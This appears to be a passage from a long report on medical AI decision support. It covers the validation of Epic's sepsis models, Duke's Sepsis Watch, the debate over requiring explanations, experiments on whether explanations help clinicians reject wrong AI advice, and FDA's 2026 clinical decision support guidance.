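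Even a weak predictor can help if staff respond to it well. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's alerts in its emergency department. Patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not lead to faster antibiotic treatment. Epic had a fair point when it told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals with other ways of working had reported benefits.

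### A more accurate and less readable replacement

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to read than a list of weights, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis.

The largest test so far covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients and was worse at every site. The new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted.

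False alarms remain common. When the researchers set each hospital's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. In Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria during that period, and the study excluded them.

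Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much measured performance depends on the evaluation method. They tested the model's second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. The usual method takes each patient's highest score from the hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, but it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, reduced the average AUC to 0.53.

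Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores over twelve hours and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Local retraining may explain part of the difference.

Both studies count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered antibiotics and a culture, a test that looks for microbes in blood or another body fluid. The researchers would therefore have recorded a false alarm if the model flagged a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed, even though an early warning is supposed to find such patients.

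According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 were still using the first.

### How Duke earned trust in Sepsis Watch

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that Duke began in 2016. Its neural network updates each emergency patient's sepsis risk every hour. Duke's clinical leaders cared most about the share of alerts that would be correct, and were willing to use a less interpretable model if it raised that share. They reasoned that doctors treat sepsis in much the same way despite its many causes, so knowing why the model raised an alert would seldom change what doctors did next.

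The team relied on local testing instead. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* reports that the team trained the model on hospital stays from 2014 and 2015, then tested it on 39,786 stays from 2018 to see whether it still worked on later patients. Sepsis Watch then ran silently on live data for three months. Clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay. They also agreed to limit high-risk alerts to four an hour so that one nurse could handle them all.

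A previous warning system at Duke had fatigued the staff with alarms, so the team did not send alerts to the emergency doctors. Instead, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the list of patients on a tablet and phoned the doctor about everyone who had sepsis or was at high risk, about 21 people a day. Patients went onto the treatment list only after the doctor had reviewed the case independently and confirmed it. The nurse then followed up on antibiotics and tests that were due.

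The phone call partly served the purpose of an explanation, because the nurse and the doctor could discuss this patient's blood pressure, recent operation or chest infection and decide whether sepsis was likely. Their reasons might have had nothing to do with how the model produced its output, but nobody presented them as an explanation of it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2019) concludes from the project that interpretability has limits as a way to secure accuracy and accountability, and that hospitals have other ways to pursue them.

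Duke also gave its clinicians a one-page "Model Facts" label, similar to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed it to explain how and when to use a model, and how and when not to. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, it covers the model's version and location, how it calculates risk, how it performed in tests, directions for use and warnings.

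*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a similar sheet for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The sheet forbids using the score to decide who gets intensive care, because the model could have learned something like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Such a sheet only works if people read it, and participants interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* warned that clinicians may ignore even essential information if it is hard to reach or full of developers' jargon.

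Duke's approach took about 8,000 hours of staff time, and the 2020 paper does not report whether patients did better. It gives figures only from before the launch, when 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours. Wong and colleagues note that reported accuracy has generally been higher for Sepsis Watch than for Epic's second version, but the studies used different patients and definitions of sepsis.

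The best evidence of benefit from an unreadable sepsis model comes from a different system. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced one. That would be a large benefit, but the study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could have contributed.

### The case against demanding explanations

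In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine has never required doctors to know why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood. They are justified in using such drugs because careful studies show that patients benefit. London thinks the same standard should apply to software, provided developers validate it for a specific task and doctors use it only for that task.

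A convincing explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound, and any reviewer could have followed it. But in a large trial that followed, patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised post-hoc explanations. Their main example is a heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected a program's diagnosis. If the map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the program responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. She is likely to assume that it responded to what she would have looked for. The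 explanation may also be wrong about the model, and she has no way to tell. They accept that developers can use such methods to look for faults across many cases, but they don't think an explanation can justify an individual decision. They would rather rely on thorough validation to justify it.

Epic's two versions of its sepsis model support relying on measured performance. The first was a readable type of model, and every customer's administrators had access to its formula, but it performed badly in Michigan. The second is harder to read and performed better at all four sites. A rule that favoured readable models regardless of accuracy would have kept the worse version. Rudin's proposal would not have, because she would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

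### Is this patient an exception?

Validation measures how well a system performs across a group of patients, but a doctor has to treat an individual. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, asks how a doctor can be confident that a system suits a particular patient without knowing in detail how its developers trained it. He mentions a program that classified skin diseases more accurately than doctors overall but missed more of the cancers. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A national average would therefore have misled a doctor on a cancer ward.

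London's supporters could answer that researchers should test the model separately on cancer wards and print the result on the label, which works for exceptions that somebody has anticipated. It does not help if the score is high because a loose sensor has recorded a heart rate of 190. An alert that displayed the heart rate would prompt the nurse to check the sensor, but so would looking at the patient, which Duke's procedure already required. A sepsis alert only prompts a closer look, so staff can check it without knowing why the model raised it. They cannot check a recommended drug dose this way, because a doctor can examine the patient thoroughly and still not know whether the dose is right.

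Accuracy also varies between hospitals and changes over time, partly because the alerts change how doctors behave. If Sepsis Watch prompts doctors to treat people who would never have developed sepsis, a later version trained on those records may learn the wrong patterns. This variation is a good reason to distrust a single validation study. It is a weak argument for explanations, because a doctor reading the reasons for one alert can't tell that the model's AUC has fallen from 0.85 to 0.75. Duke's staff had a better chance of noticing such a drop because they monitored daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs.

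The argument from responsibility is harder to answer. A doctor who gives antibiotics because "the score was 40" has no reason of her own to offer the patient if the treatment causes harm. Duke addressed this by requiring a doctor to confirm every case, so that she always had medical grounds for treatment. But that confirmation would become a formality if clinicians who train alongside such systems never acquire the skills to oversee them, which Challen warns may happen.

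### Reading the formula or testing the alerts

The Epic model had several problems, and neither inspection nor testing would have revealed them all.

| Problem with the first version | Reading the formula | Testing it on a hospital's own patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering antibiotics could affect the score | Reveals it | Reveals it only if researchers exclude scores from after the order |
| Epic had trained it to predict when clinicians would act | Does not reveal it, though the training documents might | Suggests it, if researchers define sepsis independently |
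| It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | Does not reveal it | Reveals it |
| Its accuracy depended on the hospital's mix of patients | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if several hospitals take part |

Inspection would have been quicker, since a sepsis specialist who saw antibiotics in the list of inputs in 2018 could have asked immediately whether the alerts would come too late. But she could not have told how much their inclusion mattered. Sepsis Watch also uses antibiotics and a common sepsis blood test as inputs, and Duke's team included them deliberately because they made the model more accurate. Rejecting every model with such inputs would have meant rejecting both systems.

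Displaying the reasons with each alert would have helped, but less. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" at the top of the list could have quickly dismissed the alert, since she had ordered them herself. But the model also missed sepsis in 44 of every 1,000 patients. These cases produced no alert to explain, so only a count of missed cases could reveal the failure.

Testing produced reassuring results when researchers set it up badly. In Michigan, the first version's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score and 0.47 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. To see the need for the second test, someone had to suspect that the model relied on clinicians' orders, and the list of inputs was the obvious place to get that idea. The Michigan team published that test in 2024, six years after Epic released the model.

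## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

MYCIN, PROforma and the pneumonia model all depend on a reader who notices a bad reason and rejects the advice that rests on it. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and counting how many follow it. The CAPSULE trial could not test this because its advice was always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but its participants also saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, a study cannot show whether explanations improve people's judgement or only make them more likely to follow advice.

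### A trial with deliberately biased advice

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* the best-known experiment that included wrong advice. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part online. Each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was present.

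The clinicians assessed two cases without advice, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. Six cases came with advice from an AI model, which scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the team used models it had deliberately biased. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes one that gave high pneumonia scores to patients older than 80 and another that gave high heart failure scores to patients with obesity.

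The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap of the X-ray, whenever a score reached 50. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example from the model with the age bias. The colours lie over the patient's bones, which lose density with age, rather than over the lungs. Jabbour's team expected clinicians to see at once that something was wrong.

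| Change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points | Score only (231 clinicians) | Score and heatmap (226 clinicians) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.2 |

Clinicians who saw a biased score and a heatmap lost 9.1 points of accuracy, but those who saw the biased score alone lost even more. Of every 100 judgements, clinicians got about 73 right unaided, 62 with a biased score, and 64 with a biased score and a heatmap. The heatmaps therefore recovered about two of the 11 correct judgements lost to the biased score, and this difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) comes close to misreading the 9.1-point fall as harm done by the heatmaps when it cites that figure alone while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive.

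Most of the harm from the biased scores was overdiagnosis. The clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

### What the heatmaps could not tell the clinicians

This result is a problem for anyone who wants clinicians to be the safeguard. Ghassemi and her colleagues had objected to heatmaps that cover part of a lung, because a doctor can't tell what in that area influenced the program's output. In Jabbour's trial, the colours lay entirely outside the lungs, so clinicians had the information they needed to reject the advice, but they still followed it.

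To interpret the explanation, clinicians still had to know that the colours marked what had influenced the score, recognise that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that they should disregard the score. Jabbour similarly said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Many participants may not have thought to disregard the score, because two-thirds of them had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

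A heatmap also cannot show that a score depends on the patient's age. If the screen had read "score is high mainly because the patient is 84", the clinician would have needed only to ask whether being 84 is enough to diagnose pneumonia. The trial did not test explanations in words, or arguments that give facts and dates, such as a kidney filtration rate of 62 from fourteen months ago. It is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model, but much weaker evidence about the kind of argument Fox wanted programs to display.

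The study also could not show whether explanations help clinicians notice a disease that the model has missed, because heatmaps appeared only with scores of 50 or more and a wrongly low score came with no explanation. The participants were younger than average, and they were clinicians who decide on treatment rather than radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. On the other hand, half of the AI cases used a biased model, a far higher share than any hospital would tolerate, so the clinicians had more chances than usual to become suspicious.

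Other experiments with images have found small benefits at best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

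Averages can also hide differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. When the researchers added explanations, some sonographers did worse. Their confidence rose, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

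### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Clinicians need to follow correct advice as well as reject wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A doctor who ignored every recommendation would avoid automation bias but would get no benefit from the software.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: she loses the benefit |
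| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: she makes the program's mistake | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers learn little from cases in which the doctor and the program agree from the start, because the doctor would have given the same answer without the program. To find the informative cases, in which the doctor first thought something else, they have to ask for the doctor's opinion before showing the advice.

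*Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals received advice in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and the more common and more serious failure was ignoring correct advice.

A study of brain scans also found under-reliance to be the larger problem. For *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 doctors and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a bare prediction and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil,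 2026) describes the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the advice was right in 80% of cases.

Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure, and this hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The annotations reduced the problem, especially in difficult cases where there was bleeding. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time with this help.

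Forty of the 50 recommendations (80%) were right, so participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A doctor who wrongly rejected 15% of the good advice and wrongly accepted 40% of the bad would make six mistakes of the first kind and four of the second, although she is much worse at judging bad advice. Under-reliance can therefore cause more errors than over-reliance when a system is reasonably accurate, even if the doctor often accepts its wrong advice. The figure of 1.84 applies only to correct advice, so it does not show whether the annotations helped anyone reject a wrong prediction.

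### Better on average, worse when the advice is wrong

The clearest figures on how explanations affect people's responses to wrong advice come from people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a skin cancer. The AI's predictions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some people saw only the prediction and the program's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a paragraph by a language model explaining why the prediction made sense.

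| Change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (10 images) | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong (2 images) | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All 12 images | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The last row follows from the other two. With the written explanation, the average change is

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

The explanatory paragraph raised average accuracy but also made wrong advice more persuasive. For every 1,000 images with the same mix of advice, it would add about 40 correct answers and about 11 new mistakes compared with the bare prediction. A company that measured only the average would report an improvement of 2.9 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are. If the 40 correct answers spare people worry about harmless moles but the 11 mistakes are missed melanomas, the explanation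 does far more harm than good.

It also depends on how often the program is right. If p is the share of correct predictions, the written explanation changes accuracy, relative to the bare prediction, by

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above about 58%. A program that is right 83% of the time overall is well above that threshold, but it may be right much less often for a particular group of patients. Xu and colleagues found that their AI performed poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to the explanations in the same way however accurate the program is, but they may respond differently once they notice many errors.

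### Are doctors harder to persuade?

Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 153 primary care doctors, who diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Wrong predictions had hardly any effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, so they catch bad explanations.

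That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak because the task was so hard. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues also counted participants as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, which would include a doctor who ignored the AI but didn't know the disease. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence. The students were more deferential than the doctors by this measure, so experience probably does offer some protection.

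The clinicians in Jabbour's study diagnosed lung disease as part of their job, but biased scores still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* likewise reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. Medical training does not seem to protect doctors reliably against wrong advice, at least in tasks where they cannot already see the answer themselves.

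The written explanations helped doctors less than they helped the public. Doctors gained 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A clearer benefit was that doctors who read the explanations were better at knowing when they were likely to be wrong, even when the AI was wrong. That could matter in practice, because a doctor who doubts her diagnosis can order a test or send the photograph to a dermatologist.

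### Why clinicians miss the error

The simplest reason doctors stop checking explanations is that checking takes time. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to check the reasons for a recommendation, and one recommendation in 20 is wrong. Even a doctor who catches every error spends more than 13 minutes checking for each one she finds. If the program improves until one recommendation in 200 is wrong, she spends over two hours per error. A busy doctor who stops checking is responding sensibly to her experience, and the temptation to stop grows as the software improves. Explanations do not reliably save time. In the brain-scan study, AI advice did not shorten reading times, particularly when it came with annotations.

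Doctors may also lack an opinion of their own to compare with the advice. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object that most decision support gives the doctor a conclusion that competes with her own judgement, then an explanation to justify it, so she already knows the answer when she reads the explanation. In Xu's experiment, members of the public who deferred to the AI were less able to judge its advice, since they had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw it, compared with 72.5% for the others.

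Some explanations of wrong advice contain no clear error for the reader to catch. In one of Xu's examples, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. The language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. The mole was somewhat irregular, as many harmless moles are. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely cited features that were absent, but often relied on ones that were faint or only partly present.

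The way the researchers produced these paragraphs made the problem worse. One program made the diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for it. If such a model can write an equally convincing paragraph for "melanoma" and for "harmless", the paragraph is not evidence for either. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4V, which dates from 2023, but greater capability would not fix this problem as long as the model's task is to justify another program's conclusion.

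In the metformin case, by contrast, the doctor could check the date of the kidney test. Sokol and colleagues write that bare predictions also often leave out the direction of change. A recovering patient and a worsening one can have identical measurements at one moment, so a model that uses only those measurements gives both the same prediction. A doctor who saw the last two days of measurements on a graph could tell the patients apart in seconds.

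### Asking for the doctor's judgement first

If clinicians accept bad advice because they have no view of their own, one remedy is to have them record a view before they see the program's answer. Xu and colleagues tested this by having half of the participants diagnose each image first, while the other half saw the AI's advice from the start. All participants then made a second decision.

Final accuracy was the same in both groups, for doctors and for the public. Xu and colleagues report that people who saw the AI's advice first did worse when it was wrong, presumably offset by better results on the other images. Seeing the advice first also made people defer to it more in most conditions. The largest increase among doctors, 19 percentage points, occurred when the advice came with a written explanation, though the measure has the weakness described above. Xu and colleagues call this clear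 evidence for asking the human first. It is decent evidence that the order affects how independently people judge, but little evidence that asking the human first would lead to more correct diagnoses overall.

However, a doctor who records a diagnosis of pneumonia before seeing the program's advice may defend it even when the program is right. Two common causes of diagnostic error, according to Sokol and colleagues, are sticking to a first impression despite later evidence and settling on a diagnosis before considering everything. Both seem to be more frequent among experts. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* all gave their own answer first, and their main failing was to ignore good advice. This is consistent with the order being responsible, but the study did not compare different orders, so it can't show this.

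The best choice probably depends on which mistake is worse. Asking the doctor first seems worth some lost benefit when a drug dose could kill. But asking first could do more harm than good for brain scans, where tired readers miss small bleeds that an accurate program finds.

### Showing steps, alternatives or past cases

Another remedy is to change what the explanation contains. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several explanation formats for radiologists using a language model. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and they were also better at deciding when to rely on it. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors themselves use, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU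 Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, suggests that the steps show the model's assumptions, whereas short answers and bare lists can lead to misplaced confidence.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, propose the opposite policy, that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. They argue that text such as "first I identify the relevant variables, then I evaluate them" resembles a person thinking, so readers come to see the program as a reasoner. Readers defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do, and years of headlines about AI outperforming doctors have encouraged that belief. Lack and colleagues also cite research in which explanations increased trust even when their content was random.

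Their paper is an argument without an experiment, so Spitzer's result should count for more where the two conflict. But both may be right, about different readers. Radiologists can check each step of the reasoning against the scan, while most members of the public can't do that with a mole. A language model's steps may not describe how it reached its answer, which is a separate problem, but they would still help the radiologist because she can check them.

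The finding about lists suggests that showing doctors several options may not keep them open-minded, as some designers hope. A list of alternatives without reasons makes a wrong diagnosis look more credible by placing it among plausible ones. PROforma's displays gave arguments for and against each option, which might have a very different effect, but none of these experiments tested that. A good trial would give doctors some wrong recommendations and compare showing the recommendation alone, with the reasons for it, and with the reasons for and against it.

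Some designers leave out the reasons and instead help the clinician judge how reliable the program is for a particular patient. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of presenting an AI's past performance in a controlled study of 272 participants. Participants made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on past cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy, which is the usual practice, did not improve their decisions. Gurney and colleagues draw recommendations for clinical software from this result, but the participants were not necessarily clinicians, so doctors might respond differently.

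In the metformin case, the screen might show that the program's recommendations had proved sound for 96% of all patients but only 71% of those whose last kidney test was over a year old. These figures are invented, but the second would strongly suggest ordering a test, and a doctor could read it in a moment. The overall figure, which resembles what hospitals put on a model's label, would falsely reassure the doctor. The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide which cases count as similar. If the designers match patients by age and blood sugar but not by the date of the kidney test, the warning disappears.

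Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. This result supports London's side of the dispute, because the help came from measured performance, though measured more narrowly. It also shows that asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to evaluate it.

### What clinicians ask for

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyses interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use a result within their existing work and how to act on it. They valued a system that told them something new about a patient, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these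 views are, but they suggest that developers may be writing explanations that suit people like themselves better than clinicians.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a test of AICare with 16 clinicians who treat kidney disease or assess the risk of premature birth. In early interviews, doctors had rejected bare risk scores because they wanted to see how a patient's condition had developed. AICare therefore plots the risk over time, lists the factors that matter most and lets the user open each one to see its trend. A language model adds a written recommendation.

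The clinicians found the work less demanding with AICare and felt more confident in their diagnoses, but they were no more accurate. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is still concerning, because a more confident doctor is less likely to seek a second opinion.

Senior clinicians used the display to challenge the program. They opened more of the underlying data, looked for places where the program's reasoning failed, and spent slightly longer on each case. Junior clinicians had the same evidence available but opened less of it, and mainly used the display to organise their own analysis.

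The clinicians also asked for suggestions of specific follow-up tests and for links from surprising findings to clinical guidelines, which none of these explanations provided. For example, a doctor could act on a suggestion to repeat the kidney test without first working out that the metformin recommendation was wrong.

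## Laws that require the basis of advice to be reviewable

In Jabbour's trial, clinicians followed biased advice even when the explanation showed what was wrong with it. American law nevertheless relies on professionals to review the advice they get. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, a decision-support program can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. The Act thus lets a professional's review replace the regulator's, whereas Fox had wanted reviewable decisions as one safeguard among several.

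### Four conditions for exemption

Software for diagnosing or treating disease generally counts as a medical device in the United States, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. A program has to meet all four of these criteria:

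1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory testing equipment, or patterns from monitors and similar sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient or carer.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on any of them to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

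The first two criteria concern the type of data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A program that reads chest X-rays, like the ones in Jabbour's trial, is a device even if it explains its output well. Under the third criterion, a list of treatments qualifies, even if it is ranked. A specific diagnosis or order normally doesn't, because FDA thinks that kind of output replaces or directs the professional's judgement.

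The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, so a program does not become a device because a busy doctor accepts everything it recommends. FDA adds only that developers may sometimes need to test whether their display works for its users. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can still withdraw the exemption from software that meets all four criteria if, after public comment, the Secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

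### What the professional should be able to see

FDA recommends that developers give the professional four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling. Its main example is a program that lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease, whose kidneys have almost stopped working. The last column of the table applies these recommendations to the metformin program and its fourteen-month-old kidney test.

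| What FDA recommends | In the kidney-failure example | Would it expose the old kidney test? |
|---|---|---|
| The program's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for | The decision is not urgent, and users have the time and training to understand the guidelines | No |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they must be | Diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics, in a form the program can extract from the record | Only if the developer states a maximum age for the test |
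| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation | The practice guidelines by name, with enough about how experts developed them and the studies they rest on | No |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including what is unknown | How the patient matches the guidelines' criteria, and whether any expected information is missing | Yes, if the screen shows the date |

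As a hypothetical example, the kidney-failure program might display this entry for a patient: "Transplant. The guideline recommends an assessment for patients fit enough for surgery. Age 68. No active cancer recorded. Heart scan: none found." A doctor can act on this entry without knowing how the program works. If she knows that the patient had a heart scan elsewhere, she can look for the result, and if not, she can order a scan.

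FDA's recommendations work well for missing data but less well for outdated data. The unknowns FDA mentions are missing, corrupted or unexpected values, and the kidney result of 62 counts as one of these only if the developer has decided that a kidney test can be too old. In another of FDA's examples, a program uses the number of steps that a patient with lung disease walks each day, and FDA expects the date of that measurement to be clear. A developer who followed that example would also show the date of the kidney test. No display could list the other hospital's result of 26 as missing, because the program already had a kidney result and nothing indicated that there was another.

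The FDA also warns against giving professionals too much information. It suggests putting the facts that matter most to the decision first and making further detail available to those who want it. This is sensible for a doctor with little time, but it leaves the developer to judge which facts those are.

### Why urgent decisions fail

Whether software meets the fourth criterion depends partly on how soon the professional has to act. FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. FDA also argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. By this standard, a sepsis alarm is a device even if it displays every fact behind the alert.

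Two examples about cardiovascular risk differ only in the time frame of the prediction. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this program. If a program uses the same information to predict the risk over the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it as a device.

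A doctor could read those four facts in under a minute in either case, but she can do more to check them when the prediction covers the next ten years. She can repeat the blood pressure reading next week, ask about smoking again and consult a colleague. If the prediction covers the next 24 hours, she may have to decide at once whether to admit the patient. FDA is right that a list of reasons offers little protection to someone who cannot compare it with anything else.

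*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that FDA still has not explained when a decision is "time critical". FDA's examples only partly clarify this. FDA is lenient towards software that predicts deaths within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, and towards software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury. Two other examples are the opposite of what many developers would have guessed. A program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids to prevent acidosis can be exempt, but one that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether someone with heart failure will need hospital care is a device, because FDA considers that decision time-critical.

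### When there is only one suitable option

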